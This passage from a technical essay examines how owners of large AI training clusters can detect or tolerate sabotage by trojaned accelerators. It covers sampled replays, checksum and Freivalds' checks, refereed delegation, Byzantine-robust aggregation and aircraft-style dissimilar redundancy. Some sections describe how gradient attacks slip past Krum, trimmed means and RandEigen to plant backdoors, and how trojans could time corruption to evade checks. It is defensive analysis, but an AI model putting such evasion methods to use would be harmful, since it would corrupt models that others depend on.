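| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

In the example cluster, a unit could be one replica's gradient for one step. The owner would set aside one of the 100 replicas as a checker while the other 99 train. After the 99 have sent their gradients, the owner would pick one of them at random, and the checker would repeat that replica's calculation with the same weights and training data. This repeats about 1% of the work and uses 1% of the accelerators. The checker receives the new weights in the all-gather like every other replica and works one step behind.

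With two-second steps, a replica that corrupted every gradient would produce 300 bad units in ten minutes, giving the owner a 95% chance of noticing by then. An attacker who corrupted one step a week during a three-month run would produce 13 bad units and face a 12% chance of discovery. The chance of discovering a single corrupted step would be 1%.

A single bad update to one accelerator's slice of the weights can be enough to do harm, because it reaches every replica. Checking gradients would not reveal this error, because it happens after the averaging. Adding up gradients and updating weights take only a few operations per weight, so the owner could have a second accelerator repeat all of this work and compare hashes of the results. The main overhead would be a second reduce-scatter, which adds about 1 gigabyte to the roughly 2 gigabytes that each accelerator already sends per step. To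 guard against bad gradients, the owner could also use robust aggregation, which limits the influence of a bad minority on the average.

The formula holds only if the owner chooses the sample after the results arrive, using random numbers that the suspect chips cannot predict. Otherwise, the trojan could behave correctly whenever a check was due. The formula also assumes that the repeated run exposes any error. If it does so only with probability *d*, then *s* in the formula becomes *s* × *d*. With *d* at 10%, the attacker could corrupt ten times as many units for the same risk. If the chips have identical trojans with an input trigger, *d* is close to zero.

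Catching one wrong result is more useful than the formula suggests if the owner has kept regular copies of the weights and a record of which accelerator did which computation. The owner can then repeat everything the suspect chip did and restart training from the last copy that passes this check.

### Checksum matrices

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Algorithm-based fault tolerance, a method that dates from the 1980s, does this by comparing sums. Suppose a chip has to multiply these two matrices:

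$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The checker adds up each row of *B*, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies *A* by the column of these sums. The results, 41 and 93, must equal the row sums of *C*. If the chip returned 23 instead of 22, the first row of *C* would add up to 42 instead of 41. The same check on the columns should give 62 and 72, but the second column would add up to 73. The wrong entry is where that row and column cross, and the difference of 1 shows how to correct it.

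AEGIS uses such checksums on GPUs. Lei and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 1.6% with row sums alone and 2.4% with both row and column sums. In production, they checked only a sample of the multiplications, which kept the total overhead of AEGIS at 0.86%. They also found a shortcut for attention. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so one set of gradients must have the same column totals before and after the backward calculation.

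*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) reports that the matrix multiplications that dominate training are hard to check in practice because they run in the vendor's closed software libraries, which an outside checking tool cannot modify.

Ordinary checksums also give no protection against somebody who knows how they work. Suppose the chip returned

$$C'=\begin{pmatrix}20&21\\42&51\end{pmatrix}$$

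Every entry is wrong, but the rows still add up to 41 and 93, and the columns to 62 and 72. A random defect is very unlikely to cause four errors that cancel in every row and column, but a trojan designer can produce them deliberately.

### Freivalds' check

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed a check that removes this weakness by replacing the plain sums with random ones. To test whether *AB* = *C*, the checker picks a random column *r*, computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares that with *Cr*. For the false product above, *r* = (1, 0) selects the first column, and the check finds the error because *A*(*Br*) is (19, 43) while *Cr* is (20, 42).

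The check works for any error. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If the product is wrong, some row of *D* has a nonzero entry, say in position *j*, and the check misses the error only if that row multiplied by *r* gives zero. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, at most one value of *r<sub>j</sub>* can make this happen. If every entry of *r* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a wrong product therefore passes at most half the time. Ten independent random columns reduce the chance to less than one in a thousand, and drawing the entries from a larger set of numbers also reduces it.

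Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes 8,192³, or about 550 billion, multiplications. One round of the check takes three matrix-by-column products, or about 201 million multiplications, roughly 2,700 times fewer. Ten rounds would take about 270 times fewer than the full product.

Moving the data to a separate checker is harder. The three matrices take up about 400 megabytes if each number has 16 bits. An accelerator that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would compute the product in about 1.1 milliseconds, but sending the matrices over an 800-gigabit link would take about 4 milliseconds. The accelerator therefore could not run at full speed if every product were checked this way. Checking one product in a hundred would occupy about 4% of the link, and the sampling formula would then apply.

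The attacker must not know *r* before the chip has delivered *C*, because it is easy to construct a wrong product that passes for a known *r*. A separate chip should therefore choose *r* and do the comparison. Even then, a hostile accelerator could send the correct *C* to the checker and use a different product in its next operation. Most intermediate results never leave the accelerator, so the checker cannot detect which product was used.

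### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes Zebra, a system for a buyer who needs a fast chip from an advanced foundry they do not trust, but who can also get a much slower chip from a trusted factory with older equipment. The fast chip does the computation and produces a proof that the result is correct, and the slow chip checks the proof.

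Zebra uses an interactive proof, in which the checker sends random challenges and a false answer almost always leads to a contradiction. The checker starts with a claim about the final output. The challenges reduce this to a claim about the previous layer of arithmetic, and so on back to the inputs, which the checker already has. The checker therefore never has to see the intermediate results, and the fast chip cannot send it one set of numbers while using another.

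For certain computations, the fast chip and the trusted chip together matched or beat the performance of the trusted chip alone. That is a low bar for AI training, because the trusted chip comes from an outdated factory and nobody would train a frontier model on such chips. The fast chip also has to do a lot of extra work to produce the proof, and the method needs exact whole-number arithmetic, while training uses rounded numbers. *Verde* (2025) proposes a way to check machine learning done by outsiders that takes less computation, but it still treats fully verified training as computationally demanding.

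Using a separate chip to check the accelerator's work carries over to this setting better than the proofs do. Applying one round of Freivalds' check to every product from the accelerator above would take about 370 billion operations and 370 gigabytes of matrix reads per second. Checking one product in a hundred would take about 4 billion operations and 4 gigabytes of reads per second. An older, unrelated factory could make a chip that does this, as it could the outbound limiter.

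### When honest chips disagree

These checks are simplest when two correctly working chips give exactly the same answer. But computers round numbers after almost every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the network's layout altered the loss, and that moving a job from 64 GPUs to 128 altered it by more than a defective GPU did.

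Results from different vendors' accelerators differ more persistently, because the chips split matrices differently and their multiplication circuits may keep different numbers of digits. An owner who compares the results has to accept differences up to some tolerance, and a trojan can do damage with errors that stay within it.

Rounding errors can hide a wrong result from a checksum. Training often stores results as bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128. In a row of 8,192 such numbers, the rounding errors together typically shift the sum by about 0.2. A trojan could change one of the numbers by 10% and the checksum would still look normal. Freivalds' random columns do not solve this, because they add up the same rounding errors.

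Lei and colleagues reduced the problem by calculating the checksum from the 32-bit totals that GPUs keep briefly before rounding the result to 16 bits. In their experiments, errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for checksums based on 16-bit results to catch them at the same rate. But the 32-bit totals exist only inside the accelerator, so the most sensitive checksum has to run on the suspect chip, which is fine for finding defects but not trojans.

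Small errors can also add up, so an attacker who stayed within the tolerance at every step could still push the weights a long way. Over 10,000 steps, ordinary rounding errors of random sign grow to about 100 times the size of one error, whereas errors that always point in the same direction grow to 10,000 times. The owner can look for a consistent bias by repeating thousands of the same units on two vendors' chips, since ordinary differences should average out and the bias should stand out. This works less well if the attacker changes the direction of the errors often, though that also weakens the attack. The rounding attack described earlier shows that even tiny differences can change a model's answers if they are carefully chosen.

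### Reproducible operators and refereed delegation

A better solution is to make honest chips agree exactly, so that the comparison needs no tolerance for small differences. Zheng and colleagues fix the random seeds, switch off the software's automatic tuning, force the network to add gradients in the same order every time, and rewrite the GPU programs whose results depend on timing. The time per step changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging took 70% less time. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar approach for a run on tens of thousands of accelerators, where the loss of any training step could be reproduced bit for bit.

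Comparing repeated computations for an exact match works when the chips are identical. *Verde* extends this to different types of chips with RepOps (reproducible operators), a library that fixes the order of floating-point operations on all of them. Software can set the order of ordinary additions and multiplications, but it cannot change how a vendor's matrix circuits round numbers internally. Getting identical results from different vendors' chips may therefore require avoiding some of the fastest circuits, at least for the work the owner wants to check.

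With exact agreement, settling a dispute becomes cheap. *Verde* uses refereed delegation, in which a customer gives the same job to several untrusted providers and a referee with little computing power decides between them:

1. Each provider runs the training program and records hashes of its state along the way.
2. If the final hashes match, the customer accepts the result.
3. If they differ, the referee compares hashes from the middle of the run to learn which half contains the first disagreement, then halves that part again. For a run of a million steps, 20 rounds are enough to find the exact step.
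4. Within that step, the referee looks for the first operation where the providers had the same inputs but different outputs.
5. The referee performs this one operation itself and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

The referee could be a small trusted chip. The 8,192-wide matrix multiplication takes about 1.1 trillion operations, which a chip performing 10 billion per second would finish in under two minutes. That would be far too slow for routine checks but acceptable for a rare dispute.

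The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest. *Verde* stresses that the providers should be unlikely to collude or suffer related faults, for instance because they use the same data centre. Accelerators from one foundry pose a similar risk, because if a trojan makes all the providers return the same wrong answer, the referee has no dispute to settle. The method also requires at least two complete runs. A cluster's owner could avoid the second complete run by giving several checkers only a sample of the work and using the referee when their results differ from the original.

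### Re-running samples on several trusted setups

Proposals for verifying international AI agreements combine most of these ideas. Cankaya's working paper relies on the hashes and randomly chosen replays described earlier. Several sets of equipment with different origins would repeat each sampled computation and compare results. The design separates the fast hardware that repeats the computation from the small, simple chips that calculate hashes, compare them and control what information leaves the facility. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation might replace the repeated runs if they become practical.

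In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also propose repeating parts of declared AI work, which they expect to require small, separate clusters that both sides can physically secure. They say nobody has solved the problem of recognising code and data that an operator has designed to pass a partial check while hiding something else. They note that many of the technologies they discuss do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

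A laboratory checking its own cluster has an easier task in some ways. It wrote the training code and chose the data, so it has to guard against untrusted chips but not a dishonest operator, and it does not need to hide anything from the checkers. It also has time, because it can still correct a damaged model if it finds the errors before release. After a training run, it could spend several weeks repeating samples of the computation on whatever trustworthy hardware it can find, including older accelerators or a set from a second supplier.

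If the laboratory wanted three independent setups to repeat 1% of the example cluster's work as it happened, it would need 3,000 accelerators, assuming the trusted chips were as fast as the cluster's. If they were ten times slower, it would need either 30,000 accelerators or to repeat only 0.1% of the work with 3,000. At the lower rate, the attacker could corrupt about 3,000 units of work, instead of 300, before the chance of discovery reached 95%.

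Laboratories and inspectors would both find it difficult to interpret a mismatch. Cankaya notes that a failed hash could result from sabotage, a stray bit flip or a software error, and that an attacker who can blame malfunctions has less reason to fear detection. He proposes measuring normal error rates in advance and agreeing on a procedure for investigating anything unusual. In the example cluster, accidental errors could produce a real incident every day, so a careful attacker would try to make a trojan's errors resemble them. Repeating a suspect calculation many times may help distinguish accidental errors from a trojan's. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a defective GPU, and only one run went wrong, whereas a trojan with an input trigger should fail on the same input every time.

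## Can training proceed correctly when some accelerators send corrupted gradients?

Repeating work helps an owner find a wrong result and the chip that produced it. A cluster could also keep training despite wrong results by combining gradients in a way that limits the influence of bad ones. Researchers have proved many results about this approach, called robust aggregation, since 2017, mostly with small image classifiers in mind. Nearly all of the proofs assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the gradients. That assumption is doubtful when a single bad accelerator can corrupt the gradient it computes jointly with the other 999 in its replica.

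### The Byzantine setting

The standard model has *n* workers and a server. In each round the server sends out the current weights, each honest worker computes a gradient from its own random batch of data, and the server combines the *n* gradients into one update. Up to *f* of the workers are Byzantine, which means they can send anything. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who may be traitors. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lets the bad workers cooperate and see everything, including the honest gradients and the server's rule for combining them, but assumes that the server is reliable. In the example cluster each worker is a replica, so *n* is 100.

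A plain average gives no protection. If the honest workers send $V_1, \dots, V_{n-1}$ and the attacker wants the average to be some vector *U*, the one bad worker sends

$$B = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i$$

and the average comes out as exactly *U*. Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for any fixed weighted sum, so giving some workers less weight doesn't help unless the server knows which ones are bad.

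Suppose that seven replicas train a model with only two weights, and that F and G are hostile.

| Replica | Gradient | Krum score (explained below) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.25 |
| B | (1.4, 1.7) | 0.90 |
| C | (0.7, 2.3) | 0.55 |
| D | (1.1, 2.1) | 0.35 |
| E | (0.8, 1.9) | 0.35 |
| F (hostile) | (−20, 30) | About 2,400 |
| G (hostile) | (−20, 30) | About 2,400 |

The five uncorrupted gradients average (1.0, 2.0), but all seven average (−5, 10). Using the average of all seven would move the first weight in the wrong direction and the second five times as far as it should go.

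### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight. For the first weight, the sorted values are −20, −20, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, so the median is 0.8. The median for the second weight is 2.1. The trimmed mean drops the *f* largest and *f* smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. With *f* = 2, it gives about (0.83, 2.13). Both results are slightly off because the corrupted values all lie on one side, so the rules drop honest values from the other side.

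Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, looks at whole gradients and picks one of them:

1. For each gradient, the server computes the squared distance to every other gradient.
2. It keeps only the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest of these distances, three in the example, and adds them up to get a score.
3. It uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the others.

For replica A, the three nearest gradients are D, E and C, at squared distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.18, so its score is 0.25. F and G are identical, but each needs two more neighbours, and the nearest honest ones are very far away. Krum therefore picks A. The score has to leave out the most distant gradients, because otherwise F could send an extreme value and G could get the lowest score by sending the average of the other six.

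Krum's proof requires *n* to be at least 2*f* + 3, so that a bad gradient's score always includes its distance to some honest gradients. The proof also assumes that honest gradients lie close together. With 100 replicas, 10 of them bad, its formula requires the distance between an honest replica's gradient and the true gradient to be typically less than about a twentieth of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise in the gradients, but halving it takes a batch four times as large.

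Later work relaxed the first condition. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) covers a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring gradients and tolerates any *f* below half of *n*. The guarantee weakens as *f* approaches that limit. In *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), the constant that scales Krum's worst-case error is 6(1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*)). With 100 replicas, that constant is 6.75 if 10 are bad and 153 if 49 are bad.

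Some error is unavoidable with any rule of this kind. If each of *n* machines holds *k* examples and a fraction α of the machines is bad, Yin and colleagues show that the error in the trained model is at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

for strongly convex problems, which are much better behaved than neural networks. The second term is ordinary sampling noise, and the first is the price of not knowing who is bad. With 100 replicas, the two are equal when 10 replicas are hostile. The trimmed mean reaches this limit under fairly strong assumptions about the noise. Under weaker ones, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of the median and trimmed mean also grows with the square root of the number of weights. For the 500 billion weights of the example model,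 that factor would be about 700,000 in the worst case, so the guarantee says very little about a model of that size.

These rules can also do harm when nobody is attacking. Gradients are often skewed, with a few large values that matter, and a median ignores them. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. With no attacker, classifiers trained with the median or Krum learned only the two most common digits, and their accuracy stalled at about 75%. The researchers advise particular caution with language tasks, where they expect such skew.

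### DRACO's repeated gradients

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) removes the effect of corrupted gradients by repeating work. It divides the workers into groups of 2*f* + 1, where *f* is the maximum number of bad workers, and gives everyone in a group the same data. The server takes a majority vote in each group and adds up the winning gradients. Honest workers always hold the majority, so the trained model is identical to one from a run with no attacker. The method requires no assumptions about gradient noise.

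The researchers also prove that no scheme that must recover the right answer in one pass can work with fewer copies, however the workers encode their answers. In the example cluster, three copies guard against only one bad replica. Guarding against ten takes 21 copies and leaves less than 5% of the useful output. An owner who can settle disputes with a small trusted referee, as described earlier, needs only *f* + 1 copies.

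Chen and colleagues measured the slowdown on 45 Amazon servers training ResNet-152, an image classifier, with 5 bad workers. Computing time rose from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds per step, but the whole step took only 2.3 times as long, 68 seconds instead of 30, because these servers spent most of their time sending data. A frontier cluster spends most of its time computing, so its slowdown factor would be much closer to the number of copies. A majority vote also requires honest replicas to produce bit-identical results, as in the reproducible setups described earlier.

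| Rule | Result for the seven gradients | Most bad replicas it allows out of 100 | What the protection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−5, 10) | 0 | Nothing |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.8, 2.1) | 49 | Ignores all but the middle values |
| Trimmed mean | (0.83, 2.13) | 49 | Ignores 2*f* values for each weight |
| Krum | (1.0, 2.0) | 48 | Ignores 99 of 100 gradients |
| DRACO | Not comparable, since groups share data | 49 in principle | 2*f* + 1 times the computation |

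### Attacks that stay within normal variation

The hostile gradients in the example are easy to spot. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker does better with small errors that always point the same way, because these can fall within the normal variation among honest gradients.

The attacker first works out how far it can shift a value and still control the median. If 24 of 50 workers are bad, the attacker needs two honest workers with values further out than its own to make a majority of 26. In a bell curve, 2 workers in 50 lie more than about 1.75 standard deviations above the average, so if all 24 bad workers send that value, it becomes the median. By the same calculation, 24 bad replicas out of 100 could shift each weight's gradient by about 0.6 standard deviations, and 10 could shift it by about 0.23. The attacker can estimate the average and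 the spread from its own workers, so it doesn't need to see the honest gradients.

Baruch and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with 51 workers, about 20% of them bad, and a shift of one standard deviation. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The attack cut this by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan (a combination of Krum and the trimmed mean) and 45% under the trimmed mean. It cut accuracy by only 28% under plain averaging, because the average diluted the bad values while the defences tended to select them. Plain averaging still gives no protection against a single large error.

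The same method can plant a backdoor. An attacker controlling 12 of 51 workers, using a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations, trained the classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a small bright square appeared in the corner of an image. This worked on more than 80% of images with the square under all three defences, compared with 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, a drop that a laboratory training a new model might well miss.

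*Fall of Empires* (2019) shows how a median can reverse the direction of training. Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two bad ones send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1. This reversal is possible because the honest values have different signs, which often happens late in training, when gradients are small and noisy.

Most of this would be difficult for a hardware trojan. The bad workers in these experiments run the attacker's own software, which trains a backdoored copy of the model and calculates the spread of every weight. A small circuit in an accelerator doesn't have that information. It could more easily add a consistent bias to the accelerator's arithmetic, which would also pass as normal variation. The accidental faults that Ma and colleagues measured changed gradients by no more than about 5% of their size, and a robust rule would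 probably let errors that small through.

### Using each replica's history

Median, trimmed mean and Krum look at one round at a time. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any rule without a memory keeps an error proportional to the fraction of bad workers, however long the training lasts. Their remedy is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

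$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the worker's new gradient, and β is a number just below 1 that sets how many recent steps the average mostly reflects. As with the rounding errors described earlier, an honest replica's noise mostly cancels out over many steps, but the attacker's bias remains. Averaging over 100 steps reduces the noise to about a tenth. A shift of 0.6 standard deviations, too small to detect in one step, then equals about six standard deviations of the averaged noise. In the example cluster, each accelerator would have to store a gigabyte of its own running averages.

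Karimireddy and colleagues combine this with centered clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result *v* and limits how far any worker can pull it:

$$v' = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right)$$

The server counts a worker's vector in full if it lies within a distance τ of *v*, and otherwise shrinks its difference from *v* to length τ. In the two-weight example, if *v* were the honest average and τ were 1, F and G together could move the result by at most 2/7. Unlike Krum, centered clipping doesn't compare pairs of workers. In tests on an image classifier with 25 workers, usually 5 of them bad, momentum generally improved every rule, and centered clipping did best in almost all cases. The proof covers only up to 10% bad workers, and its bound contains a factor of 4,000 that the researchers did not try to reduce.

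The proof also requires the same workers to be bad throughout. If different workers can be bad in each round, a running average cannot expose them, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that convergence becomes impossible. They suggest registering every participant in advance, which works against outsiders who change their names but not against tampered chips that take turns sending bad gradients. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) tolerates some switching if the number of rounds with a switch grows more slowly than the length of training. The limit is roughly the square root of the number of rounds, or about 1,000 in a run of a million steps if constants are ignored. A trojan on a timer could easily switch more often than that. Switching does not affect DRACO, because it votes on each round separately, and its tests picked new bad workers at random in every round.

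### Tests on language models

Tests of these methods on language models are still small or very different from frontier training. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) trains a model with about 400,000 weights on Shakespeare, with 3 bad workers out of 20. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) fine-tunes models with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion weights, but only to sort texts by topic, and on one workstation with a single GPU.

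The strongest aggregation rules search for the direction in which the gradients vary most. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) reports that this search is too computationally demanding for a language model, so most of these rules fall short of their guarantees in practice. The paper names one exception, RandEigen, which looks for outliers in random low-dimensional projections of the gradients.

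Corrupted updates can get past RandEigen, a filter meant to remove them, if they are made to look ordinary. Researchers showed this in federated learning, where many data owners train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. Some owners want to leave a watermark, a faint statistical pattern that would later prove that somebody used their data. RandEigen filtered out most existing watermarks. The researchers then adjusted the watermarked updates to look like ordinary ones, and the pattern built up over many rounds until they could detect it reliably. When 13.3% of the data carried the watermark, the probability of seeing such a strong signal by chance was about 5 in 100 billion. The watermark was harmless, and the method did not depend on a particular aggregation rule. An attacker with the same control over a minority of workers could presumably use it to plant something harmful,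 although nobody tested that.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is one of two projects that have pretrained much larger models on strangers' computers. Its model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with at least eight suitable GPUs could join. Each participant trains alone for 30 steps and then submits a compressed update. A validator picks some of the updates, applies each one separately to the model, and measures whether the loss improves on a small sample of data. It also scales updates relative to their median size so that no single one can dominate. The finished model performed about as well as similar models from ordinary data centres. Lidin and colleagues do not prove that the method is robust, and a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged would probably pass the validator's test. A cluster's owner could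 use the same kind of validator if it ran on trusted hardware. Testing 100 separate updates after every step would take a lot of computation, though testing a few of them occasionally might not.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-weight model over the internet with 330 contributed machines. Their system copes well when machines drop out. One of its protections against malicious behaviour checks the software package that each new machine runs, but this check would not detect a trojan in the chip. No public test appears to have measured how much overhead a robust aggregation rule adds to pretraining, even at this scale.

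### One bad chip in a replica of a thousand

In most of these experiments, a worker is one machine. In the example cluster it is a replica of 1,000 accelerators, all of which contribute to the same gradient. A bad accelerator passes wrong activations to its neighbours, so the errors can spread through the rest of the replica in the forward and backward passes. A replica's gradient is trustworthy only if all 1,000 chips are. If a fraction *p* of all chips is bad and they are scattered at random, the chance of that is

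$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

| Bad chips out of 100,000 | Expected share of replicas with at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 70 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips split into 100 replicas of 1,000, bad chips are placed at random, and one bad chip is enough to corrupt a replica's gradient. If 1% of the chips are bad, each replica has a 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004, chance of being clean, so the cluster would probably have no clean replicas. Every rule that needs an honest majority of replicas fails at around 70 bad chips, or 0.07%. The proof for centered clipping holds only if at most 10% of replicas are corrupted, a limit reached with about 10 bad chips. An attacker who could choose the positions would need only 50 bad chips to defeat the majority rules, one in each of 50 replicas.

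An aggregation rule that keeps no memory of earlier steps is sensitive to how many replicas go wrong in the same step. At Meta's rate of one faulty device per thousand, 63% of the replicas would contain at least one defective accelerator, but such chips err so rarely that two replicas would seldom fail in the same step. Robust aggregation therefore suits these accidental faults quite well.

Smaller replicas would help against deliberate corruption. If 1% of chips are bad, a group of eight accelerators, as in *Covenant-72B*, has a 92% chance of containing no bad chips. For a rack of 72, the chance is 48%, just below half. But frontier laboratories choose replica size for speed and memory, and shrinking replicas that far would sacrifice some of one or both. The owner could also group chips by supplier instead of mixing them. If all the bad chips sat in 49 replicas of 1,000 chips each, there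 could be 49,000 of them and the median would still have an honest majority.

An accelerator that computes its activations correctly and corrupts only the gradient it sends does much less damage. The owner could take the median separately at each of the 1,000 positions. If 1% of chips were bad, that would be about one of the 100 accelerators at each position, well within the limit. But taking the median would not stop a trojan that alters activations, which is no harder to build.

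### Summing around a ring

A robust rule needs the individual gradients, but ordinary training software adds them together as they pass between accelerators. In the ring described earlier, the tenth accelerator to handle a slice receives only the sum of nine gradients, and no single replica's contribution can be recovered from that sum. A hostile accelerator in the middle of the ring can also change the sum it passes on, which alters the contributions of all the replicas before it. In-network reduction also hides the individual gradients.

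The owner could replace the ring with a direct exchange. Each of the 100 accelerators at a position would send 99 slices of 10 megabytes, one to each of the others, and collect 100 versions of its own slice. Each would send about 1 gigabyte in total, the same as in the ring's reduce-scatter. It would need a gigabyte of memory for the slices and would sort 100 values for each of 5 million weights, which is little work for a GPU. Krum would also be feasible. Each accelerator could compute distances for its own slice, and the accelerators could then sum them, with each contributing only 4,950 numbers, one for each pair of replicas. A direct exchange is harder on the network because 99 senders may reach one accelerator at once, and nobody appears to have measured the slowdown in a large cluster.

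The mathematical guarantees still depend on a reliable server, but here the suspect accelerators do the server's job. A hostile accelerator can ignore the median and send out any values for its slice of the weights, so an attacker with 1% of the chips directly controls 1% of the weights. Blanchard and colleagues suggest running several copies of the server. The hash comparison described earlier for weight updates would also work here, since every chip should compute an identical median from the same 100 inputs.

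### When every chip carries the trojan

Karimireddy and colleagues show that once more than half of the gradients are bad, the error of any aggregation rule can be unlimited, because the server cannot distinguish the honest gradients from the bad ones. A foundry that altered every accelerator could corrupt more than half of the gradients whenever it chose.

Baruch and colleagues tested what happens when the values from all the workers shift at once, by amounts small enough to pass for noise. A shift of half a standard deviation cut the accuracy of their photograph classifier from 59.6% to 28.4%, and that of a digit classifier from 96.1% to 89.0%. They combined the values by plain averaging, but no other rule would have helped, because when all the values move by the same amount, their median does too.

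Robust aggregation would still help if only a few of the tampered chips sent corrupted gradients at once, which depends on what triggers them. Counters that start when each chip powers up would activate at scattered times, unless the owner restarted the whole cluster together. A trigger that responds to a rare value in the data would activate only in the replicas whose batches contained it. DRACO is weaker than the median against such a trigger because, like the other duplicated computations described earlier, it gives every copy the same data, so the trigger would activate in all of them. A trigger that responds to something common in all text would activate in every replica and defeat both DRACO and the median.

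If a cluster uses a good robust rule, an attacker who relies on rare triggers can therefore do little more than introduce errors small enough to look like noise. To do more, the attacker would need the trojan to fire in at least half of the replicas in the same step. The random re-runs described earlier would then pick a corrupted replica at least half the time, but they would expose the corruption only if they ran on chips without the trojan.

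## What do aircraft and defence systems show about relying on dissimilar hardware?

One way to keep checking chips from sharing a trojan is dissimilar redundancy, which means giving the same job to independently designed hardware. Airliners have relied on it since the 1980s. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the positions of the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to the actuators that move the rudder, elevators and other surfaces. A wrong command or the loss of every computer can crash the aircraft. According to *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, regulators want the chance of any catastrophic combination of failures to be about one in a billion per flight hour.

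### Nine lanes on the Boeing 777

The 777 has three primary flight computers, which calculate the commands, and four mainly analogue units that turn those commands into signals for individual actuators. Each flight computer has three lanes, and each lane does the full calculation by itself. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reports that the three computers share one design, but the lanes within each computer use different microprocessors and have their own power supplies. The aircraft therefore has nine lanes of three kinds.

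Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, describes two rounds of comparison:

1. The three lanes in a computer calculate the same command simultaneously, and one of them, the master lane, transmits the computer's data. If one lane produces a wrong result, the other two mark it as failed.
2. Each computer then compares its own command for an actuator with the commands from the other two and selects the middle value. It sends that value on, so the actuator units receive the same command from all three computers.

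If the three commands for a control surface were 4.0, 4.1 and 9.0 degrees, all three computers would send 4.1. This is the coordinate-wise median from the previous section, applied to one number from each of three replicas.

Choosing the middle value requires at least three values. The 777 has three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. If one has failed and the other two differ by more than a preset amount, the computers discard both readings, because nothing shows which one is right. For the same reason, a flight computer shuts down when it loses a second lane. Airlines may keep flying a 777 indefinitely with one of its nine lanes failed, for ten days with two failed lanes if they are in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer out of action. If the flight computers become unusable, the actuator units can work without their commands, and cables still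 operate two of the wing spoiler panels.

This arrangement tolerates a flaw in one kind of processor. Even if the flaw struck all three copies at once, each computer would lose one lane and continue on two. But if two kinds of processor shared a flaw and produced the same wrong answer, they would outvote the correct lane in all three computers, and the second round would compare three identical wrong commands. An attacker at a foundry that made two of the three processors could cause this deliberately.

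*Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005) describes a later Boeing design in which each computer has two lanes instead of three. The two lanes use different processors and compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions). As with the two altimeters, a disagreement does not show which lane is at fault, so the safe response is to stop that computer and rely on the others.

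### Two kinds of computer on the Airbus A320

The A320, which entered service in 1988, has five main fly-by-wire computers of two types. According to *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001), Thomson-CSF built two of them around a Motorola processor, and SFENA and Aerospatiale built the other three around an Intel processor. The two teams also worked from different specifications. Any one of the five computers can fly the aircraft safely.

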